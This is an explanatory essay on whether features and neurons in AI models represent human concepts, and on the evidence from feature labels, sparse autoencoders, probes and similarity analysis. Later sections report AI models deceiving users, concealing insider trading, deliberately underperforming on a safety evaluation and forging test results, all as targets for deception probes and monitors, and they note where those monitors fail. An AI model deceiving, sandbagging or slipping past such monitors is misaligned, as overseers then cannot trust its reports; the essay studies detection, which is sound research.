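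Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Among networks with between three and ten neurons in the middle layer, the average correlation was 0.934. The middle layers' correlation with the input averaged only 0.232, so they weren't just copying it. They also coded the samples in four ways to give some networks different "sense organs". Networks using the three codes based on measurements of light agreed well with one another, with correlations above 0.8. The fourth code numbered the samples in an order that ran from colour to colour. Networks that used it agreed less well with the others, and in a second experiment the correlation was only about 0.3, which the researchers put down to shorter training. Networks that do the same task therefore don't necessarily have the same structure.

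Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's objection. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore called his response "an egregious ignoratio elenchi", meaning that it missed the point. They had asked about spaces whose dimensions are properties, such as size, but Laakso and Cottrell had compared spaces whose dimensions are neurons. In an example from the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, one person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents it as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The two positions match even though the people are thinking about different properties.

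Even when two people judge things along some of the same dimensions, it may be unclear whether they share a concept. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, except that one of them also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. A similarity score could measure this difference, but it couldn't determine whether the difference is large enough that they have different concepts. Similarity also depends on the respect in which things are compared. A zircon resembles a diamond in most ways, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a diamond.

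By 1998 Churchland had added that meaning also depends on causal links between the network and things in the world. He needed something like this because distances alone can match by coincidence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Laakso and Cottrell's method also relies on a link to the world, since they labelled each point with the colour sample that produced it. But Fodor and Lepore ask why causal links, if they can make a dimension mean "red", can't also make a concept mean "dog". If they can, a concept's position isn't needed to explain its meaning.

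Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that a high score from Laakso and Cottrell's method is still good evidence of shared content when two networks have learned to give the same responses to the same samples. A low score is less informative, because two networks can sort samples into the same groups but arrange the groups differently. People and language models learn from very different samples and don't learn the same responses, so Shea's argument doesn't show that a high score between them is good evidence of shared content.

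Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of named features, which could be candidates for the missing dimensions. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the view that a word's meaning is built from such features, each contributing to some degree. Allowing degrees helps with Fodor's complaint that hardly any word has an exact definition. But Fodor also objects that if "red" consists of "coloured" plus something else, the something else seems to be just "red". We also can't use the features' names to answer Fodor and Lepore's original question, because we are trying to check whether those names are accurate.

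### Sameness by function

A frog snaps at small black things that fly by because such things were usually flies in the past, and frogs that ate flies survived. According to Ruth Millikan and other philosophers, this history determines what the frog's internal state represents. The state has the function of tracking flies, so when the frog snaps at a pellet, the state misrepresents the pellet as a fly. Shea has broadened the theory so that learning from feedback can also give a state its function.

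In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin applied this theory to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text:

1. A state can refer to skin only if it has a function that concerns skin.
2. The parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for.
3. GPT-3 is for producing likely continuations of text.
4. So nothing in GPT-3 refers to skin or rashes.

Butlin reached the opposite conclusion about a possible medical chatbot. Its purpose would be to diagnose patients, and it could hardly do that without tracking whether a patient has a rash. He added that the chatbot would need to recombine its representations. For example, a system with concepts of skin, plants, red and green should be able to represent green skin as well as red skin and green plants.

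One objection is that GPT-3 seemed to know about the world, since it answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. Butlin replied that GPT-3 might represent only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He also denied that using a model to answer trivia changes what its states represent, just as opening paint tins with a screwdriver doesn't change what screwdrivers are for.

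What counts as success for a model depends on how it is trained. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland, though it correctly predicts what people are likely to write. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model is judged only on whether it predicts the actual next word, so "Warsaw" still counts as a success. Most chatbots then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Since people prefer true answers at least partly because they are true, Williams argues that this stage can give a model the task of getting facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Butlin's distinction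 between language models and chatbots is then one between stages in the training of a single model.

Butlin's argument about GPT-3 also has a gap. Even if a system is only for predicting text, one of its parts may do that job by keeping track of the world. Williams gives the example of a model continuing a text by someone bad at geography. It might first work out the right capital and then change it to a likely mistake. Butlin's argument makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

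Williams suggests an experiment that could settle such cases. A researcher would shift a model's internal arrangement of countries and cities, either towards the real capitals or towards the pairs most common in text, such as Australia and Sydney. If the model relies on the real capitals, the first shift should improve its performance more than the second. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed two models' internal activity for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But they didn't compare this with a shift based on word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true. Both models were pure predictors, and Williams thinks the right measure for those is how probable the text is.

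Butlin's conclusion about GPT-3 doesn't carry over to today's agents. Developers train these agents partly on tasks with results that a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. By Butlin's standard, an agent trained this way could refer to files, bugs and programs. Reference to skin is harder to establish, because someone who compares two answers about a rash usually doesn't see the rash, so training rewards answers that match that person's beliefs about rashes. Those beliefs are mostly true because people have looked at skin. A defender of the functional theory can trace the model's connection to skin back to those observations, but most of that connection consists of other people's words.

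The functional theory also applies to each feature separately. A feature represents deception only if it helped the model succeed at something that involved deception. It isn't enough that the model as a whole has learned to be honest. If the feature formed in pre-training because it helped predict the dialogue in spy novels, and later training didn't change it, its function may still be to predict dialogue.

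Many people find it strange that history should matter so much to what a thought is about. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing Swampman, an exact copy of a person. On a strictly historical theory, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, although he behaves just like the original. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes Shea's response that Swampman's states start to gain content once he learns from what happens to him. This makes the result easier to accept, but his states still have no content at first. Similarly, a random number generator could in principle produce the same weights as a trained medical chatbot. Measuring the activity of the two models would reveal no difference, yet on the functional theory only the trained chatbot would refer to rashes.

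### Sameness by a shared language

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what our thoughts are about depends partly on other speakers. In Burge's best-known example, a man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis. The alternative, that he had a true belief about some other condition that he happened to call "arthritis", is hard to square with his accepting the correction. Butlin uses this idea to argue that chatbots can share human concepts:

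1. People who use a word and accept correction from others share its reference, even if they understand it poorly.
2. A chatbot can use our words and accept correction.
3. So a chatbot can have concepts with the same reference as ours.

For example, a chatbot that knows tattoos are ink marks on the skin might apply the word to lines drawn with a marker pen, then stop when the user corrects it. Butlin also describes a way to share a concept that doesn't require a willingness to be corrected. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can still keep track of curlews by relying on a friend who can. A chatbot could similarly keep track of headaches by relying on people who say they have one.

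Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, use a thought experiment to suggest that using our words isn't enough to share our concepts. In it, a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It has never come across a coconut, and most people feel that its messages about coconuts don't refer to anything. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at new questions, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière, noting that language models often give plausible replies to such questions, change the story so that the islanders never notice the switch.

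The octopus resembles a model that has only learned to predict text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists what philosophers who tie meaning to the environment say such a model lacks: bodily action, participation in a community, and inquiry that aims at truth. Chatbots and agents now have some of this, since they can accept corrections and look things up. But their deference is limited. A model that gives way to anyone who objects isn't deferring to experts, and a correction given in conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the next user may have to give it again.

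Other philosophers hold that some concepts, such as pain or red, require experience. Butlin mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but learned English, earned a degree and wrote books. It would be odd to say that she didn't understand the word "red". Her case shows that someone can understand a word without having the sense it concerns, but not that someone could do so without any senses, since Keller could feel heat, pain and the shape of objects.

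The argument from a shared language is more convincing for a model's words than for its features, because other speakers use and correct the word "coffee" but not a feature. A researcher's label doesn't solve this, since the feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". If any of that model's words refer, its word "coffee" refers to coffee, regardless of what activates the feature. To extend the argument to a feature, researchers would need to show that the model relies on the feature when it uses the word and that correcting the model's use of the word changes when the feature is active. Butlin makes the claim only for concepts associated with a word.

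A feature that responds to deception only when the word "deception" appears is seriously limited as a tool for monitoring a model, because a model that is deceiving its users is unlikely to mention the word.

### Dog, or dog-like texture?

Suppose an image classifier has a feature that is active on pictures of dogs, but also on a furry cushion. We would like to say that the feature means "dog" and that the classifier has made a mistake about the cushion. But perhaps it means "dog or dog-like texture", and there was no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because an "or" can always turn an error into a correct response. His point can be set out as an argument:

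1. If a feature means "dog", its activity on a cushion is an error.
2. A correlation between a feature and its causes includes both dogs and cushions, and doesn't mark either as an error.
3. So correlation alone can't make a feature mean "dog".

Landau and Keren use the problem to criticise claims that different models are converging on the same representations. They focus mainly on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve because they are approaching a single underlying reality. If two classifiers both mistake cushions for dogs, their similarity scores will be just as high as if neither did. They accept that the scores may show that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but deny that this shows what the structures represent.

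Landau and Keren recommend finding out which parts of a model carry content, how those parts contribute to success and failure, and what other parts do with them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example that fits this advice. A network compares shapes and nearly always follows a simple procedure, in which a pattern of activity stands for "the two shapes are the same". For one pair of different shapes, the pattern occurs anyway and the network gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the shapes, because this helps explain the error. That explanation depends on knowing what the network was supposed to do, which is why Landau and Keren turn to functional theories.

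Functional theories don't remove the problem entirely. Frogs survived because the flies they ate were food, so the frog's state might mean "fly" or "food". The dog classifier is clearer in one respect. People labelled its training pictures "dog" because of the dogs and not the fur, which is a good reason to say that its final answer means "dog". But an earlier feature may have contributed to that answer just by detecting fur. If so, that feature represents a texture, and a researcher who labels it "dog" is mistaken, even though the classifier is working correctly.

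People also mistake cushions for dogs, and we still think they have a concept of dogs, so the disjunction problem doesn't justify denying concepts to machines in particular. It does give us reason to distrust any label based only on the inputs that activate a feature.

### How much a concept requires

Even if a feature refers to dogs, it may be too limited to count as a concept. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea argues that human concepts connect general thinking with special-purpose systems, such as those for sensation, movement and emotion. For example, someone who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a door can imagine turning it on its side. The philosopher Sarah Fisher pointed out that language models lack many of these systems. They don't seem to have a map of the space around them or representations of movement, and it isn't clear that they evaluate anything as good or bad.

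Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that this is a deep difference between people and current chatbots, but doesn't conclude that chatbots have no concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A demanding definition would require everything that human concepts do, while a more modest one would require only that a system can combine its representations freely, and might cover young children, computers and some other animals. Shea also thinks a language model that has learned how colours resemble one another might already have something like a special-purpose system for colour. He would rather list a system's abilities and explain what they allow it to do than argue about the definition.

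This is sensible advice, but the choice of definition still matters. A model could satisfy the modest definition and refer to sofas, yet be unable to imagine a sofa the way people do when they move one.

### What each theory would count as evidence

The theories would send a researcher to look for different things. Suppose that a medical chatbot has a feature labelled "rash".

On Churchland's theory, the researcher should check whether the chatbot places rashes close to hives and eczema and far from broken legs, as doctors do. A later version of his theory also requires a causal link between the feature and actual rashes. For a chatbot that handles only text, any such link would have to depend on what patients write.

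For a functional theorist, the best evidence would be a training history showing that the feature helped the chatbot earn rewards on tasks where success depended on whether a patient really had a rash. If the history isn't available, the researcher could run Williams's experiment to test whether the chatbot does better when its internal activity matches medical facts or when it matches common phrases.

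Followers of Putnam and Burge would look at how the chatbot responds to correction. A user could explain that a sunburn isn't what dermatologists mean by a rash, and the researcher could check whether the feature stops responding to sunburn for the rest of the conversation. The user should also give wrong corrections, to test whether the chatbot can distinguish a dermatologist's correction from a guess.

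To address the disjunction problem, a researcher needs inputs that separate the feature's possible meanings. The feature should be active when a patient describes itchy red spots without using the word "rash", and inactive when someone regrets a rash decision. If the feature fails either test, the researcher should check whether the chatbot then gives the wrong advice.

Finally, Shea's modest definition requires that concepts can be recombined. A chatbot that can represent a rash on a calf and a burn on a neck should also be able to represent a burn on a calf and a rash on a neck, and to ask sensible questions about each.

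## Evidence from the inputs that activate a feature

Most labels are based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Researchers run a model on a large collection of text or images, pick out those examples, and name what they have in common.

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, that one of its neurons responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had found something similar in people in 2005, when a single neuron in a patient's brain responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The similarity suggests that CLIP may have had the human concept of Spider-Man, but another of its neurons matched human concepts less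 closely. It responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and printing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

### How a label earns its score

Goh and colleagues inspected neurons by eye. With tens of thousands of features, researchers use language models both to label the features and to check the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most, and a language model wrote a short label describing them. They then collected 100 other passages, 50 that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that didn't. A second copy of the language model used only the label to predict which of these passages activated the feature. The label's score is the fraction of correct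 predictions, so guessing scores about 0.5.

This method is called detection. In another, called fuzzing, the researchers mark words in each passage, and the language model judges whether the marked words activated the feature. Both take less computation than predicting the feature's exact activity at every word.

Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, used only 14 passages per feature, ten of them random. A random passage seldom activates a rare feature, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time.

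A more serious weakness is that random passages make the test too easy. Suppose a feature is active only on spy novels and its label is "deception". The judge will correctly pick out the spy novels and reject recipes and football reports. The label is too broad, but only a passage about another kind of deception, such as tax fraud, would reveal this, and a random sample of 50 may not contain one.

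### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures in AI research, where probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

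Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared feature labels from trained and random models. They replaced the learned weights of several Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, with random ones. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of both versions, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the features' labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, they also replaced each word's starting vector with new random numbers every time the word occurred, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

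The control suggests that the random models did so well because the word "piano" still has the same starting vector each time, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find a "piano" feature. A judge given the correct label "piano" will predict the feature's activity accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about pianos.

To see whether trained models had more abstract features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which with logarithms to base 2 is

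H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature that is active only on "piano" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight instruments has an entropy of 3. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy is a rough guide, because a feature that responded to eight unrelated words would also score 3. Still, the two kinds of model do seem to differ in a way that the label scores miss.

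Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on a Pythia model with about a billion weights, and included tests for which they knew the right answers. One of these measures how well a single feature can identify a known property of a text, such as its language or the profession of the person it describes. Features from the trained model did much better than those from the random model on this and most of the other tests with known answers. The random model scored higher on one of them, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that this test isn't suited to comparing different models. The trained model's label scores were only slightly higher.

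This result is good evidence against the view that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. It doesn't resolve the problems with the label scores, and one detail also weakens the case for probes. A probe fitted to the trained model's raw activity was 94% accurate on these properties, but a probe fitted to the random model's activity was 84% accurate. Most of the probe's success therefore required no learning by the model, since the words of the text were enough.

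Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines how active each feature is on a given input, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. They fixed the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The labels from this third version scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

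That conclusion is right about the tests, but the third version is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a quite different direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The model in this experiment has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The features could therefore still learn a great deal. For labels, the version with a random encoder is the fairest test, because the encoder determines which inputs activate a feature. Only about 30% of features in that version had labels that scored above 0.7, so learning clearly helps, but that is still a worryingly large share for randomly chosen features.

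Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, combined about 20 at a time, with some used much more often than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance, but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. If deception is rare in the text used to train an autoencoder, the autoencoder is likely to miss a deception feature.

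### Training the autoencoder again

Chance also affects which features an autoencoder finds, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model, with the same text in the same order but different seeds. They paired the features to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even when they compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

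Shared features had better labels on average, but some features with good labels did not recur. One such feature, whose label scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words.

These percentages depend on the design of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design, and earlier studies using smaller autoencoders of that design reported that over 90% of features recurred. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

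Features that recur also seem to matter more to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activity and predict text. Unstable features had weak effects individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. Yet groups of unstable features often reflected a stable structure, much as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested 640 features in each of three settings with vision models. In the three settings, 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (58%) of the features carried over to all four other seeds.

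The model stayed the same in all these comparisons, so a feature that fails to recur reflects one of several ways to divide up the model's activity. The model may still have the concept. Anyone relying on a "deception" feature should retrain the autoencoder a few times and check whether the feature comes back.

### Human concepts, other concepts and single neurons

Researchers can avoid this instability by studying the model's own neurons, which don't change when somebody retrains a tool. They had largely given up on neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 Freiesleben reviewed the evidence, mostly from image classifiers, for the popular beliefs that networks learn human concepts and that they store each one in a single unit, such as a neuron.

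Freiesleben finds the evidence for the first belief mixed. Developers can take part of a trained classifier and adapt it to a new task with few new pictures, which wouldn't work if it had learned only the quirks of the old pictures. But noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. One explanation is that networks also use patterns that people ignore. Sweaters, for example, have a typical texture that predicts "sweater" quite reliably, although people recognize them in other ways. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and speculates that useful non-human concepts far outnumber useful human ones.

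He considers the evidence for storage in single units very weak. Much of it comes from network dissection, the method behind the aeroplane neuron described earlier. Researchers compare the part of a picture that activates a unit with the part that people have marked as, say, an aeroplane, and divide the overlap by the total area the two parts cover. The best examples reached only about 30%, and the researchers counted anything above 4% as a match. If each part covers 100 squares of a grid, an overlap of eight squares is enough for a match. One network had as many as 37 "airplane" units. Removing a unit reduced performance on the most relevant class by only about 8% on average, though the loss was 50% in one extreme case.

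*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, is far more optimistic about neurons. In it, Nick Cammarata estimated that, when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the difference to better tools, better models and a misunderstanding of how neurons develop. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs.

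The 90% is a preliminary estimate that depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with how much of this weak activity one includes. Critics want more evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

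In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of a newer Qwen model and write descriptions of them. A judge using these descriptions could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would activate a neuron, although the other passages were again random text. In a harder test, the agents wrote new passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

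The model they chose may be unusually easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token. A researcher explaining a single prediction would have more neurons to read in the larger model, even if each had a clear label.

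*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

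These findings weaken Freiesleben's case against labelling single neurons, at least for language models, but leave much of his position intact. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if removing that part takes away or changes what the concept does. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so facts are still spread out, even if each neuron involved is readable. A neuron can also be easy to describe without matching a human concept. The most famous confusing neuron, in an early image classifier, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron is understandable, but it doesn't stand for cats or for cars.

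### Truth and deception probes in new situations

A probe needs no automatic label, because the researcher chooses the property in advance and supplies examples of it. But the examples may also share another property. Freiesleben imagines a probe for basketballs fitted to pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange things. The probe might detect the color orange instead. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't show which property it detects, but testing it on pictures of a white basketball and a bowl of oranges would.

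*SAEBench* includes a test built on this problem. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then test it on biographies that include female professors and male nurses, where relying on gender leads to mistakes. A transfer test like this separates two properties that coincided in the training data and shows which one the classifier was using.

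The simplest transfer test for a truth probe is to add the word "not" to a sentence. A probe that tracks truth should change its output between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", while one that tracks which words usually go together will probably give similar outputs for both. In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes fitted to plain factual statements did badly on negated versions. The probes were accurate on the kind of sentence they were fitted to, but the label "truth" was wrong, or at least premature.

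Deception probes have done better on some tests. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research fitted probes to a Llama model's activity in simple situations, such as following an instruction to be honest or dishonest about a fact. They then tested the probes in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety evaluation. When comparing a random deceptive response with a random honest one, the probe gave the deceptive one a higher score 96–99.9% of the time, depending on the situation. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

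This transfer is impressive, and it suggests that the probe learned more than the wording of its examples. But the probe may not be accurate enough to use as a monitor. If 100 of a million messages were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest messages. Success in a few new situations also doesn't guarantee success in others. *Liars' Bench*, a collection of over 70,000 lies and honest answers from late 2025, covers several kinds of lie and reasons for lying. The detectors it tested, some of which used the models' internal activity, consistently missed certain kinds. They especially missed lies that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone, which are the ones a probe would be most useful for catching.

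Neurons avoid one source of this trouble because nobody has to fit them to examples. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes choosing neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then using them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

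### What a matching set of inputs can show

A feature that responds to the right inputs gives some evidence about what it refers to, and the evidence is much better if the researcher has also looked for inputs that would prove the label wrong. Räz suggests using artificial datasets for this and combining several methods. For a deception feature, a researcher could write pairs of passages that differ only in whether a speaker means to mislead. For example, a seller could say in both passages that a car's faulty brakes are fine, but know about the fault in only one. A feature that responds equally to both passages tracks something like falsehood rather than deception.

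Lists of top examples are particularly bad for finding what a feature misses. Karvonen and colleagues describe a problem called absorption, which arises because autoencoders are trained to activate as few features as possible. A pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with a "pig" feature can activate one fewer feature by leaving the "mammal" feature inactive on pigs. The "mammal" feature then responds to every mammal except pigs. Its top examples would all be mammals, and a researcher would label it "mammal" without noticing the gap. Similarly, a "deception" feature could respond to nearly every kind of deception but not to forged test results, because a more specific feature responds to those. To find such gaps, researchers have to start from examples of the concept and check whether the feature is active on them.

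Some ambiguities, such as whether a feature represents aeroplanes or shiny tubes, may remain however many examples we examine. Even a perfect match between a feature's activations and a concept would not show what the feature causes the network to do. A spam filter and a program that writes spam could each have a feature that is active on exactly the same messages, though the filter uses it to block them and the program uses it to produce more.

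## Evidence from comparing similarity structure in people and models

Anyone with an ordinary conception of dogs knows that dogs are more like cats than like buses. Researchers can collect such judgements from people and from models and compare them without first finding a feature for "dog". The comparison covers many concepts and the relations between them, so it is mainly evidence about conception.

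### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tests whether two systems represent the same pairs of items as alike or different. Neuroscientists introduced it under that name in 2008, but Laakso and Cottrell had already used much the same method to compare neural networks that sorted colours.

Suppose we want to compare people with a language model on four items: dog, cat, car and bus. We first need a dissimilarity for every pair. We could ask people to rate each pair from 0 (identical) to 10 (completely different) and average their ratings:

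| People | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| car | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| bus | 9 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

For the model, we could record one layer's activity for each word, work out the cosine similarity of every two vectors, and subtract it from 1:

| Model | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| cat | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
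| car | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| bus | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each table contains six different pairs, since the lower half repeats the upper half. The scales differ, so we compare only the order of the pairs. From most to least alike, people's order is dog–cat, car–bus, dog–car, cat–car, dog–bus, cat–bus. The model swaps dog–cat with car–bus, and cat–car with dog–bus. Spearman's rank correlation turns this into a score:

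ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Four of the six pairs are off by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. ρ ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders. A model that separated animals from vehicles but reversed every finer comparison would still score 0.37.

Since RSA needs only these tables, it can compare a transformer with a person, or even with a brain scan.

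To interpret a score of 0.89, we need to know how well people agree with each other. If a second group of people rated the same pairs and their table had a correlation of 0.9 with the first group's, then 0.89 would be about as good as we could expect from any model. Researchers call the correlation between two groups of people the noise ceiling.

### Finding the odd one out

Different people use rating scales differently, as *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) points out. Many researchers therefore ask for a choice instead of a number. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three photographs and picks the object least like the other two. The largest studies use THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects.

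Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, explain that three objects are better than two because the third provides a context for comparing the others. A tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, but if the third object is wine, people may group the milk and wine instead. Given a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, people could group the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

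To find the noise ceiling, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and kept the 614 that still had at least 20 answers after they removed careless participants. A model scores highest by giving the most popular answer every time. If 60% of people pick the rock, a model that picks it matches 60% of their answers. The ceiling averaged 67.3% over the triplets, while guessing scores 33.3%.

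They also looked for the properties behind people's choices. Their method gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and defines the similarity S of two objects as the sum of the products of their numbers. The probability that people pair objects i and j and reject k is then

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

For example, suppose there are two dimensions, "food" and "red", and a tomato is [2, 1], milk is [1, 0] and a lipstick is [0, 1]. The similarity is 2 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The formula predicts that 67% of people will reject the lipstick, 24% the milk and 9% the tomato. In the real procedure, a computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. A penalty keeps most of the numbers at or near zero, much as in a sparse autoencoder. Researchers don't choose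 the dimensions in advance, but name them afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on each one.

The human dataset has since grown to 4.7 million usable judgements from 12,340 people, which is still only 0.44% of the possible triplets. It yields 66 dimensions, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists their names, including "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "red" and "tubular".

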